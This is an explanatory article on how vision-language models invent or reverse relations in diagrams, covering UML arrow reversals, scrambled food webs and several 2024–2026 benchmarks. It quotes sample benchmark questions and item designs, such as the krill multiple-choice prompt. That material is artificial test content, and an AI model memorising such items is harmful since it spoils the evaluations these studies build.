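# Hallucinated Relations in Large Vision-Language Models

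## What it means for a model to invent a relation

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Papers also use the terms LVLM (large vision-language model) and MLLM (multimodal large language model). Suppose a VLM is shown a class diagram, which software engineers use to plan a program, with an inheritance arrow running from a box labeled Mammal to one labeled Elephant. In UML, the standard notation for these diagrams, an inheritance arrow ends in a hollow triangle that points at the parent class, so Elephant is the parent here and Mammal is the child. This reverses the real relationship between the two, but the diagram is clear, and a model asked whether Elephant inherits from Mammal in it should answer no.

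Many models answer yes. The case comes from *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026), which reversed the arrows in thousands of UML diagrams. The instructions explained the notation and told the models to disregard outside knowledge about the class names.

The answer "yes" is true of elephants in general but doesn't match the picture. That doesn't matter to someone who wants to learn about elephants. But someone checking whether a colleague drew the arrow backwards gets a wrong answer when the arrow is backwards, which is the error the check is meant to catch.

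### From the picture to the answer

Most current VLMs combine a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Qwen3-VL, a family of downloadable models used in many experiments on relations.

The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. The vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures and their captions, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and, to some extent, its surroundings. The adapter converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, often merging neighbouring ones. In Qwen3-VL, it compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single one, called a visual token. The visual tokens then enter the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says of an earlier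 Qwen model. The language model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on all the image and text before it.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a downloadable model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, which makes 4,096 vectors. Averaging reduces these to 256 visual tokens, each standing for a block 56 pixels wide. An arrowhead in a busy diagram may fill a small part of one block. The encoder passes information between patches before the averaging, so the arrowhead need not be lost. But its direction has to be preserved as a detail in a few of those 256 vectors, while the word "Elephant" in the question reaches the language model as text.

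A prior is an expectation a model has learned before it processes the picture, for example that dogs are animals and not the reverse. Priors can enter at several points along this route.

The language model is the most obvious one, since developers train it on text before they connect it to an encoder. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's joint training, only the adapter is trained, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. All the parts then train together. By the time joint training begins, the language model has already processed many sentences describing elephants as mammals. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong et al., 2025) reports that language models trained from scratch on text alone also pick up priors about how things look, in some cases enough to do visual tasks without any image.

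Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Pixels to Words* that encoders built to match pictures with captions keep the general meaning of an image but discard fine spatial structure. This loss is separate from the language model's priors, but it leaves the model with less visual evidence to check them against. Their "native" model has no separate encoder, but it still starts from a language model trained on text, so it inherits whatever priors that model learned.

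An image can also trigger a model's prior expectations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, and asked models to count the features. Accuracy rose by 21 points when they removed the background, so the background had been prompting the usual answer.

Finally, a prior can override the visual evidence when the model answers. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) identifies a layer partway through the network where the image begins to meaningfully affect the answer. Even a model that has taken in the evidence may not use it. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models answered questions about the visual evidence and then gave a final judgement. When the wording carried a very strong prior, final accuracy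 was lower even among cases where the model had answered every question about the evidence correctly.

### Diagrams as graphs

A relation is a link or arrangement between two things in a picture, as distinct from the things themselves. Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, make the distinction exact by treating a diagram as a graph G = (V, E). V is the set of things in the diagram and E is the set of relations, each of which is a pair of things from V. An ordinary diagram with three classes looks like this, if (x, y) means "x has an inheritance arrow to y":

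V = {Animal, Mammal, Elephant}

E = {(Elephant, Mammal), (Mammal, Animal)}

Order matters in each pair. Three things can form six ordered pairs, and this diagram has arrows for two of them. Reversing the first arrow replaces (Elephant, Mammal) with (Mammal, Elephant) in E but leaves V unchanged. A model can therefore recover V by reading every label correctly and still get E wrong.

Hou and colleagues also distinguish explicit relations, which are shown by a mark such as an arrow or a connecting line, from implicit relations, which appear only through placement, such as left of, above or behind. In a test, a researcher can erase an arrow and leave the boxes where they are, but cannot erase "left of" without moving something, because any two things in a picture have some position relative to each other.

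In this field, hallucination means a mismatch between what an image contains and what the model writes about it. *HalLoc* (2025) sorts these mismatches into objects, attributes, relations and whole scenes. It counts a false "door to the left of the image" as an attribute error, since it concerns one object, and a false "mirror above the sink" or "man holding an apple" as a relation error. The definition only compares the text with the image, so it doesn't explain why the model went wrong.

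For that purpose, it is more useful to ask whether an answer is grounded, meaning that it changes when the relevant part of the picture changes. A grounded answer is not necessarily correct. A model that interpreted every arrowhead backwards would give grounded answers that were always wrong, while one that ignored the arrows and relied on general knowledge would be right whenever the diagram happened to match the world.

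### Filling in and overriding

A model can invent a relation in two ways. It can add one that is absent, outputting an arrow between two things when E contains none. It can also override one that is present, as in the elephant example, where E contains (Mammal, Elephant) and the model outputs (Elephant, Mammal).

GPT-4o gave the same answers about one food web after Hou and colleagues deleted its arrows and again after they replaced them with random ones.

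When a model fills in a relation, nothing in the picture contradicts it, and a careful answer would be that the diagram shows no such link. When it overrides one, the picture does contain evidence against the answer, and something has kept the model from using that evidence. Filling in is only possible for relations that can be missing, like an arrow or a grip on an apple. Errors about relative position are nearly always overrides, since some arrangement is always visible.

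### Three causes of one wrong answer

"Elephant inherits from Mammal" is a prior-following error, meaning a wrong answer that matches what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. The term describes only the answer, which could have at least three causes.

The model may follow a prior even though it can read the arrow. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues replaced meaningful names with initials, so that "Dog" and "Animal" became D and A. Initials give no hint about which class should be the parent. A model that does well on the lettered diagrams but fails on the reversed ones can read arrows, so its errors come from the names. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, use worked examples instead. When a model says that a three-legged peacock has two legs, they show it examples with other animals, such as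 a five-legged dog, and ask again. If the answer becomes three, the model could already count legs. Across five tasks, sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectation and by only 2.9 points on pictures that match it.

The model may also fail to use the mark even when its internal states contain the information the mark conveys. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B on plain graphs whose nodes carry single letters. It correctly answered 81.2% of questions about whether an edge exists but only 53.9% of questions about which way an edge points, where guessing would give 50% on either. No prior about the world can explain the poor result on direction. Yoshida and colleagues could still recover the direction with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's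 internal states to test whether they contain a piece of information.

Clutter makes such failures worse. In *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026), models had to follow a winding line and list the markers along it. Their accuracy held fairly steady until the line first crossed itself, then dropped sharply.

The third possibility is that the model relies on a visual cue that is usually right but happens to be wrong. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) gives a clear example from a rendered scene, in which a cube stands nearer the camera than the gap between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap is 60, but in the scene itself the cube would easily fit through. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not fit when shown the image, and that it would when given a map of the same scene from above. The error comes from the cube's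 width in the image, not from knowledge about cubes. Class diagrams have a comparable cue, because people usually draw the parent class above the child. A model that took the upper box for the parent would misread any diagram with the parent below the child, regardless of the names in the boxes.

We can tell the causes apart by taking a diagram the model gets wrong and changing one thing at a time. In the elephant case, if Mammal sits above Elephant, the names and the layout both favour the wrong answer. If only one cause is at work, the changes should have roughly the following effects.

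| Cause | Replace the names with letters | Put Elephant on top, keep the arrow | Redraw the arrow larger and clear of other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a prior | Error disappears | Error stays | Error stays |
| Missing the mark | Answers become guesses | Error stays | Error disappears |
| Following a misleading cue | Error stays | Error disappears | Error stays |

In real cases, the first two causes often work together, because a model that misses the arrow still has to answer and falls back on its prior. Replacing the names also does not rule out a layout cue if the boxes stay in the same place. One changed answer may be due to chance, so researchers run these comparisons over hundreds or thousands of pictures.

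### Why a right answer on an ordinary picture settles little

Most diagrams are drawn correctly, and most photographs show things in their usual places. On such pictures, a model gives the same answer whether it reads the relation from the image or recalls the usual one.

Suppose a model reads the arrow on a share r of questions, always correctly, and answers the rest from its prior. On prior-conforming images, which agree with the prior, it scores r + (1 − r), or 100%, whatever r is. On prior-conflicting images, which contradict the prior, it scores r. A model that reads one arrow in ten and a model that reads nine in ten therefore both score 100% on prior-conforming images, but they score 10% and 90% on prior-conflicting ones.

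Cheng and colleagues measure the difference directly with a conflict gap, which is accuracy on prior-conforming images minus accuracy on matched prior-conflicting images. For the imaginary model, the gap equals 1 − r. Real models also misread arrows, so the gap should be read alongside a score on prior-free images, whose labels create no expectation.

Correct answers can also hide a model's reliance on a visual cue. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, examined pairs of objects at clearly different heights in the frame of real photographs. The lower object was nearer in 76.3% of the pairs, so a model that ignored depth and always picked the lower object as the nearer one would do fairly well on a test made of such pairs.

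The type of question also matters. Hou and colleagues call a question knowledge-free if the picture alone answers it, such as which animal an arrow connects to the fish, and knowledge-required if it also needs background knowledge, such as which animal preys on krill. A model may answer a knowledge-required question correctly without using the arrows. The crudest check is the blank-image test, which repeats the same questions with the image removed or replaced by a blank one and measures how much of the score remains.

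In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) examined a popular dataset for visual question answering, the task of answering written questions about images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those that began "Do you see a". A model given only the questions scored 48%, while the best model that also had the images scored 60%. To counter this, they paired each image, where they could, with a similar one that gave the same question a different answer. A model without the images cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must get at least one wrong.

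## Deleting and scrambling the arrows of a food web

A food web shows which living things in a habitat eat which others. Each arrow normally runs from the eaten to the eater, so an arrow from krill to squid means squid eat krill. Food webs are useful for studying invented relations because a model's training data may already cover what squid eat, and an experimenter can delete or redraw the arrows without changing the animals shown.

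Hou and colleagues removed every arrow from one copy of a marine food web that included squid, fish and krill, and replaced the arrows in another copy with random ones. They then asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, two questions about each version. The first was a multiple-choice question about a predator. The second was how many food chains the web contained, where a food chain is a separate route along the arrows from a plant to an animal at the top of the web.

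GPT-4o gave the same two answers all three times. Its choice of predator was right for the intact web. In the scrambled web, the correct predators were options A and C and the correct number of food chains was 4, so both answers were wrong.

| Version of the web | A model that reads the arrows | A model that follows its prior | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The predator and the count that the arrows show | The usual predator, and a count based on usual diets | The usual predator, and a count |
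| All arrows deleted | No predator, 0 chains | Same as for the intact web | Same as for the intact web |
| Random arrows | Option A or C, 4 chains | Same as for the intact web | Same as for the intact web |

### How much three pictures can establish

Results from the food web with its arrows deleted are weaker evidence than they seem. Hou and colleagues' standard question about a shrew's predator is "Which is the predator of Shrew?", which doesn't mention the diagram. The general instructions told the model to inspect the diagram, but also to answer with one of the options. Someone who could read arrows perfectly would notice that there were none, remember what eats shrews and choose that animal. That would be a reasonable answer, and it wouldn't involve misreading the diagram.

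The food-chain count is harder to justify. A web without arrows has no routes to count, so the answer should be 0. GPT-4o is also unlikely to have memorized the count, because no textbook gives the number of food chains among one illustrator's selection of animals. To repeat its count, GPT-4o must either have reconstructed the web from training data about diets or produced a number it would have given for any web of roughly that size, and the case study can't show which.

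A repeated answer is stronger evidence that a model is following its prior when the arrows are scrambled than when they are deleted, because scrambled arrows contradict the old answer. Suppose a model following its prior repeats its answer 95% of the time in either altered web. A model that reads arrows might repeat its answer 90% of the time in the deleted web, since it has to choose something and biology is the best remaining basis for a choice. A repeated answer then favours the prior by 95 to 90, which is almost no evidence. In the scrambled web, the arrow-reading model would repeat the old answer only by mistake, say 10% of the time, so a repeated answer favours the prior by 95 to 10.

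Even so, the scrambled result has possible explanations other than the prior. Illustrators tend to put plants at the bottom of a food web and top predators at the top, and randomizing the arrows doesn't move the animals. A model that treated the higher animal as the predator would also have repeated its answers. So would a model with a slight preference for one option letter, especially as Hou and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. Random arrows may also cross each other in ways an illustrator would avoid. GPT-4o may have tried to trace them, failed, and answered from biological knowledge instead.

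The case study therefore shows that these answers were not grounded, but it doesn't show why. It used only one diagram, one model and two questions, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

### Running the test properly

The first thing to fix is the wording. A question that separates reading from recall should state what an arrow means, restrict the answer to the arrows in the picture, and allow for there being none. For example:

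*In this diagram, arrows run from the eaten to the eater. Going only by these arrows, which animal eats krill? A) squid, B) penguin, C) crab, D) seal, E) no arrow leaves krill.*

Option E should appear with every version of the web, and it should sometimes be the correct answer for an intact web, such as when the question is about a top predator. If it appeared only when the arrows had been deleted, its presence would reveal that the web had been altered.

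It is less clear how much simply telling a model to ignore background knowledge helps. Hou and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the diagram, not its prior knowledge, and its accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. But they tested this on their ordinary synthetic and real diagrams. Background knowledge usually matches the real diagrams, so a model that followed the instruction would have lost a source of correct answers. The instruction would need testing on scrambled diagrams, where following it could raise accuracy.

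A model that is allowed to answer "none" may still use that answer badly. *SciFigBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on diagrams from AI research papers. One task names a box and asks for the text of every box that its arrows lead to directly, or of every box with an arrow leading directly to it. Models are instructed to return an empty list if there are none. GPT-5.5 tended to supply links that weren't there, scoring 12.8 out of 100 when the correct list was empty and 43.8 when it had one entry. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, a small downloadable model, often missed real links, scoring 68.0 on empty lists and 24.3 on lists of one. An average over both kinds of question would hide this difference, so experimenters should score them separately.

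Some of GPT-5.5's errors on empty lists may come from reading arrows backwards, since the box in these questions had arrows only in the other direction. The sample was also small. Wu and colleagues gave the commercial models 2,000 of their 40,670 questions, and only about 65 of those 2,000 would have an empty list as the answer.

In Hou and colleagues' scrambled web, two of the four options were correct, which makes a lucky guess more likely. It is better to redraw the random arrows until exactly one option is correct and it differs from the original answer. The experimenter should also keep the number of arrows the same, so that the scrambled web is no more crowded than the original, and shuffle the options between versions to expose any bias toward a particular answer letter.

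With many webs built this way, the wrong answers become informative. Suppose each question has four options: the newly correct animal, the animal that was correct before, and two others that were never correct. A model reads the arrows on a share r of the questions, follows its prior on a share p, and guesses evenly on the remaining share g. It then chooses

- the newly correct animal with probability r + g/4,
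- the old animal with probability p + g/4,
- each of the other two with probability g/4.

Subtracting the last rate from the first two gives r and p. If a model chose the new animal 50% of the time, the old one 30% and each of the others 10%, it would be reading the arrows on 40% of questions, following its prior on 20% and guessing on 40%. Real models' answers don't divide so neatly into these three kinds, but the comparison distinguishes a model that relies on its prior from one that can't follow the lines. Unless the experimenter also moves the animals, p would still include any errors caused by the layout.

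Scrambling changes every relation at once, so it can't show which arrow a model misread. Reversing one arrow at a time, as Cheng and colleagues did with class diagrams, gives a cleaner comparison.

### The larger test suite

Hou and colleagues' main evidence comes from a much larger set of questions, which tested whether models could read relations at all. They tested the three commercial models, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, between June and September 2024. The abstract of their paper, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICML, mentions six models, but the full tables cover nine. The models tested are now at least two years old.

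The suite contains synthetic and real diagrams. For each experiment on synthetic diagrams, Hou and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, each showing two to nine things chosen from a list of 377, with random arrows between them. An arrow might join a bird to a domino, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The 1,001 real diagrams come from existing collections of science illustrations. They include 462 food webs and food chains and 205 life cycles, along with diagrams of circuits, the solar system, the water and carbon cycles, and the layers of planets and stars.

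Every question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. In some questions, the model must pick out a thing or a relation, such as which of four pairs an arrow connects. In others, it must count, for example how many things are connected to the cow. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives average accuracy over the nine models, with GPT-4o's accuracy in separate columns.

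| Questions about | Picking out, average | Counting, average | Picking out, GPT-4o | Counting, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: text labels | 87.5% | 81.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Synthetic: icons | 77.5% | 71.4% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Synthetic: implicit relations | 67.0% | 40.9% | 77.3% | 55.3% |
| Synthetic: explicit relations | 58.9% | 52.6% | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| Synthetic: explicit relations between related words | 70.9% | 53.3% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
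| Real: things, knowledge-free | 79.7% | 62.2% | 93.6% | 79.1% |
| Real: things, knowledge-required | 82.6% | 61.8% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Real: relations, knowledge-free | 60.0% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Real: relations, knowledge-required | 68.7% | 54.5% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

These averages come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different figures in places, such as a rise of 11.6 points where the table has 12.0.

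In the synthetic diagrams, the models were much better at reading labels than at identifying which labels an arrow connected. GPT-4o picked the right label almost every time but missed the connected pair on nearly a quarter of the questions. LLaVA struggled even with labels, which lowered all the averages. Without it, the models would average 93.6% on text labels and 61.9% on explicit relations, a slightly wider gap.

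This gap can't come from priors about the world, because the arrows were random. The models were failing to read the mark.

Hou and colleagues tested whether their drawing style had caused the models' errors. They enlarged the arrowheads to up to twice their original size, varied the line thickness from half to four times the original, and coloured the arrows black, red or blue. Accuracy fell by 1.74 points at identifying connected pairs and rose by 0.3 points at counting, so the original arrows were apparently not too small or faint for the models.

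Changes to the prompt didn't help much either. Average accuracy on connected pairs was 58.9% with step-by-step reasoning and 54.7% without it. Adding four worked examples lowered accuracy by about 3 points on picking out relations and 6 points on counting them. Wang and colleagues' examples for altered animals did help, as described earlier, but those models could already count legs. Examples may help less when a model has trouble detecting which boxes a line connects.

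The models had difficulty with position even when no relation between two things was involved. For instance, when Hou and colleagues placed labels in a three-by-three grid and asked which one was in the top row, average accuracy was 71.6%. The models did better with labels away from the centre.

The synthetic questions about arrows cover only whether two things are connected. "Which one of the pairs is connected in the diagram?" has the same answer whichever way the arrow points. A model could score 100% without telling an arrowhead from a tail, so these results probably understate the difficulty of questions about who eats whom. Yoshida and colleagues' later results on edge direction suggest the same.

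### Where knowledge raises the score

The models averaged 68.7% on knowledge-required questions about relations in real diagrams, almost ten points more than when asked only which random things an arrow connects. Hou and colleagues had expected the knowledge-required questions to be harder, because real diagrams are usually more complicated than the synthetic ones and a question about predators requires knowing what a predator is. Two further comparisons suggest that the models were using background knowledge to make up for reading the diagrams poorly.

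Hou and colleagues generated new synthetic diagrams in which arrows joined only things with related names, such as a doll and a toy. They measured relatedness with Word2Vec, an older language model that represents words as vectors, and counted two names as related if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.5. They asked the same question about connected pairs as before. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 70.9%, and all nine models improved.

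Only 1,901 of the roughly 71,000 possible pairs of names passed the threshold, so the new diagrams may also have had fewer arrows, which could have made them easier to read. But fewer arrows should also make counting easier, and counting accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 53.3%, which is evidence against this explanation. Knowing that dolls and toys go together helps a model guess which pair has an arrow, but not how many arrows there are.

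The second comparison uses real diagrams and asks two questions about the same animal in the same picture. One asks which entity has a connection to the shrew, and the other asks which is the predator of the shrew. The answer to both is the great horned owl. The predator question also requires knowing the direction of the arrow and the meaning of "predator", so a model that relied on the arrows should do no better on it. But the models averaged 68.7% on the predator question and 60.0% on the connection question. For questions about things instead of relations, the difference was only 2.9 points.

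Knowledge can also interfere with a knowledge-free question, as in one of Hou and colleagues' examples. The picture shows the Earth at four points in its orbit, with an arrow from June to September, and the question is which entity is connected to June. GPT-4V and GPT-4o chose "summer", with the explanation that the June solstice marks the start of summer in the Northern Hemisphere. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose September, which the arrow connects to June.

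A model can also do well on the real diagrams without reading arrows by ruling out options that don't appear in the picture. Hou and colleagues took the wrong options from the correct answers to other questions of the same type, then checked by hand that none of them was right, so some don't appear in the diagram. For example, the options for what comes after "earth in summer" are "full moon", "perigee", "earth in fall" and "earth in june". A model can rule out the first two because the diagram has nothing to do with the Moon. The scores on real diagrams are therefore likely to overstate how well the models read relations, and the comparison with synthetic diagrams is less reliable than it seems. The shrew comparison is more reliable because the wrong options for both questions were chosen in the same way.

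Neither comparison shows that the model was wrong to use its knowledge. A person who couldn't quite see where a line ended would also use what they knew about owls, and would usually be right. Almost all the diagrams in the suite agree with what the model already knows, so they can show that this knowledge helps, but only the single scrambled web addresses how often it overrides an arrow the model could have read.

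Hou and colleagues also sorted the real diagrams into five groups of more than 100 each, based on the number of things in them. As the diagrams grew, accuracy on questions about things stayed steady, but accuracy on questions about relations fell noticeably. They conclude that the models' apparent success with relations came mostly from simple diagrams.

This result is weak evidence against the view that the models relied only on their priors. A model that ignored the arrows and relied on knowing, for example, that owls eat shrews should do about as well on large webs as on small ones, unless large webs contain more obscure animals. Their worse performance on large webs suggests that the models got some information from the arrows in small diagrams and lost it as the number of arrows grew.

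### How well newer models read arrows

Two benchmarks from 2026 test more recent models on ordinary diagrams. Of the two, SciFigBench tests arrows more directly. Wu and colleagues collected 4,352 diagrams from papers at seven AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. The diagrams show how a method works, with boxes for its components and arrows for the flow of data between them. Software made a first attempt at locating the text, boxes and arrow ends, and twenty trained annotators checked the results.

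The benchmark has five tasks. In the first, the model reads the text in one or more highlighted boxes. In the second, it decides whether an arrow leads directly from a red box to a blue box. In the third, it counts the arrows that enter or leave a box. In the fourth, it decides whether any route along the arrows, however long, leads from red to blue. The fifth is the listing task described above, which combines reading text and following arrows. Guessing would give 50% on the second and fourth tasks.

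| Model | Reading text | Direct arrow | Any route | Counting arrows | Listing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.2 | 67.3 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 70.9 | 59.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

No model did much better than a coin toss at finding routes, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.3%. Increasing model size helped much more with reading text than with finding routes. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5-VL, the text-reading score rose by 51.1 points and the route-finding score by 1.0.

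Models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer yes or no. On the direct-arrow task, Qwen3.5-VL-27B mostly answered no, and was right on 96.4% of the questions where the answer was no but only 22.2% of those where it was yes. GPT-5.5 was right on 54.7% and 57.0%, respectively. One way to correct for such a bias is to add the two accuracies and subtract 100, which gives 0 for any model whose answers are unrelated to the picture, whether it always answers no or answers at random. The Qwen model scores 18.6 and GPT-5.5 scores 11.7, so both got some information from the arrows, but not much.

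Some questions whose correct answer is "no" reverse a real arrow, with the red box at its head and the blue box at its tail. GPT-5.5 answered only 35.3% of these correctly, so it usually said "yes" even though the arrow ran the other way. Its sample would contain only about two dozen such questions, so the exact figure is unreliable. Qwen3.5-VL-27B got 96.6% of them right, but a model that nearly always answers "no" would do that without using the arrowhead.

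Wu and colleagues then tried helping the models with SciFigCue, a tool that automatically finds the arrows and marks where they start and end. For the direct-arrow task, it adds a second picture showing the arrows separately from the rest of the figure. This raised Qwen3.5-VL-27B's accuracy from 59.2% to 70.1%. They also ran a version of the scrambling test on the smaller Qwen3.5-VL-9B. Its accuracy was 50.8% without help, 56.6% with the correct markings and 49.9% with markings of the same style that didn't match the real arrows. The improvement therefore came from the information in the markings, not simply from the extra lines. Unlike GPT-4o in the food-web case, this model changed at least some of its answers when the arrows it was shown changed.

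Another comparison suggests that seeing the arrows is a bigger problem than working out where they lead. Wu and colleagues gave the automatically detected boxes and arrows to an ordinary program that follows routes step by step. It answered 65.2% of the route questions correctly, compared with 50.2% for Qwen3.5-VL-27B. With arrows corrected by human annotators, the program scored 100%, as expected, because the correct answers come from those same annotations. A language model might still make mistakes when following a correct list of arrows, so the comparison doesn't rule out a reasoning problem.

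These scores probably underestimate what the models can do, because Wu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level available. Most of the commercial models they chose were also small, fast versions. Changing the boxes from red and blue to green and purple raised Qwen3.5-VL-9B's accuracy on routes from 46.3% to 52.3%, a bigger change than most of the gaps between models on that task. The overall ranking of the three models tested for this colour effect stayed the same.

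*ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Its benchmark contains 2,400 charts, including 300 flowcharts. Half of the flowcharts are in English and half in Chinese, and each half is split equally among clean digital images, photographs of printed pages or screens, and photographs of hand-drawn flowcharts. The model has to write out the whole flowchart in Mermaid, a simple text format for diagrams, rather than answer questions about it. It lists every box and then every arrow (the sets V and E from the previous section). Each model gets one attempt, without tools.

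A program compares the model's list with the correct one and gives each flowchart a similarity score:

s = 0.6 × (match between arrows) + 0.4 × (match between boxes)

Peng and colleagues then calculate the share of flowcharts that reach each similarity threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, and average these ten shares. On this measure, GPT-4o scored 49.8 on English flowcharts and 27.1 on Chinese ones. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 58.1 and 35.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 65.6 and 63.1, the highest average of the models tested.

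The arrow portion of the score has also changed. When Peng and colleagues recalculated the results with the weight on arrows raised from 0.2 to 0.8, GPT-4o's score over both languages fell from 40.5 to 37.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 60.8 to 66.5. Arrows were the weaker part of GPT-4o's transcriptions, as Hou and colleagues' results would suggest, but not of Gemini's.

That doesn't mean Gemini 3.1 Pro reads arrows better than labels, because the scoring is lenient on arrows. The match for one arrow is the average of three parts: the box where it starts, the box where it ends, and any text written on it. If neither the real arrow nor the model's version has text, the third part counts as a perfect match, so a model that writes A to C when the real arrow goes from A to B still scores at least 0.67. The main measure accepts any match of 0.60 or more, so an arrow to the wrong box can get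 most of the credit, even though it would send someone following the flowchart to the wrong step.

Stricter measures give much lower scores. Seed2.0 Pro, one of the strongest models in the benchmark, scored 58.3 on flowcharts in Mermaid format with the usual tolerance and 32.4 when only exact matches for boxes and arrows counted. It reproduced 4.0% of the flowcharts without any error, but a single wrong character in a label counts as an error, so this figure doesn't measure arrow reading alone.

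Image quality also affects scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.0 on digital images of flowcharts and mind maps combined, but 64.2 on photographs of hand-drawn ones.

The two benchmarks are hard to compare. ChartArena includes larger models, gives partial credit and uses flowcharts, whose steps often follow an obvious order. SciFigBench uses crowded research figures, tests models on individual arrows and allows them little or no reasoning. Neither includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so current systems may score higher.

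Both benchmarks also leave the original arrows in place, so a model that has learned that an encoder usually feeds a decoder, or that "check password" usually comes before "show account", can get many of these arrows right without detecting them.

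## Reversing a single arrow

In the July 2026 study that supplied the elephant example, Cheng and colleagues reversed single arrows in thousands of class diagrams and changed nothing else. Because they tested so many diagrams, their results show how often the error happens, which the single scrambled food web could not show.

### Four relations with a direction

The Unified Modeling Language (UML) grew out of attempts in the 1980s and early 1990s to standardize drawings of software designs, according to OpenDSA's *The Unified Modeling Language*. A class is a type of thing that a program handles, such as a customer or an invoice, and is drawn as a box with its name at the top. Lines between the boxes show how classes are related, and Cheng and colleagues used four of these relations.

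| Relation | How UML draws it | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Solid line, with a hollow triangle pointing at the parent class | Dog inherits from Animal |
| Aggregation | Solid line, with a hollow diamond touching the whole | Team is the whole, Player the part |
| Composition | Solid line, with a filled diamond touching the whole | House is the whole, Room the part |
| Dependency | Dashed line, with an open arrowhead pointing at the class that the other one needs | Printer depends on Document |

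Composition is the stricter kind of part-whole relation. A room normally disappears with its house, while a player can outlast the team. Reversing the "arrow" in either kind means moving the diamond to the other end of the line.

The direction of some of these relations is easier to infer from general knowledge than that of others. An animal is not a kind of dog, but a programmer could reasonably make Document depend on Printer.

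### How the matched pairs work

The benchmark starts with 6,000 prior-conforming diagrams. Each has a prior-conflicting partner with the same class names in the same places but the mark at the opposite end of the line. PlantUML drew both sets. Any systematic difference in accuracy between them must therefore come from the reversal.

Two more sets have 6,000 diagrams each, and every diagram in them contains three classes and an additional relation. One set is fully reversed and the other is mixed. The prior-free set, which uses initials in place of names, has only 3,156 diagrams because many pairs of names shorten to the same initials and Cheng and colleagues kept only one copy of each. The five sets total 27,156 items, each with one question and shown at three image sizes.

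The model first lists the class names in the diagram, to show that it can read them. A separate prompt then supplies the names and a question about one relation, such as whether Elephant inherits from Mammal. The model has to answer True, False or Unknown, using Unknown when the image is unreadable or the arrow's direction is unclear. It must not write out any reasoning, which probably lowers the scores of models that have no hidden reasoning.

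The prompt explains the notation, rules out outside knowledge and calls the arrow's direction authoritative, so a model has no good reason to think the question is about real elephants. But a warning like this doesn't remove the prior's influence. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models altered images and told them either to consider only the image or to ignore it, and the models followed neither instruction reliably. One model, told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind and give the usual colour, still answered red.

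Cheng and colleagues summarize each model's results with the conflict gap, which is its accuracy on prior-conforming diagrams minus its accuracy on the matched prior-conflicting ones. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, scored 97.95% and 87.95%, a gap of 10.00 points, or about ten fewer correct answers per hundred diagrams when the arrow was reversed. The gap is a net figure, because a model can also get the reversed diagram right and its ordinary partner wrong.

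### Two classes and three

The eight open models, four InternVL3.5 and four Qwen3-VL, fell from about 69% to about 36%, a mean gap of 33.48 points.

GPT-5.4 had almost no gap on two-class diagrams, but it still misread some of them. Its accuracy on prior-conforming diagrams works out at about 91%, which is lower than Mini's. It had particular trouble with composition in the middle image size, where it scored 62.33% on ordinary diagrams and 68.17% on reversed ones. Results like this offset a small gap elsewhere, such as at the original image size, where GPT-5.4 scored 97.8% on ordinary diagrams and 94.0% on reversed ones.

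With three classes and reversed relations, GPT-5.4 scored 86.05% and Mini 65.41%. Cheng and colleagues report that the two models lost an average of 18.62 points, but most of this comes from Mini, which lost about 33 points while GPT-5.4 lost about 5. The open models lost an average of 45.28 points.

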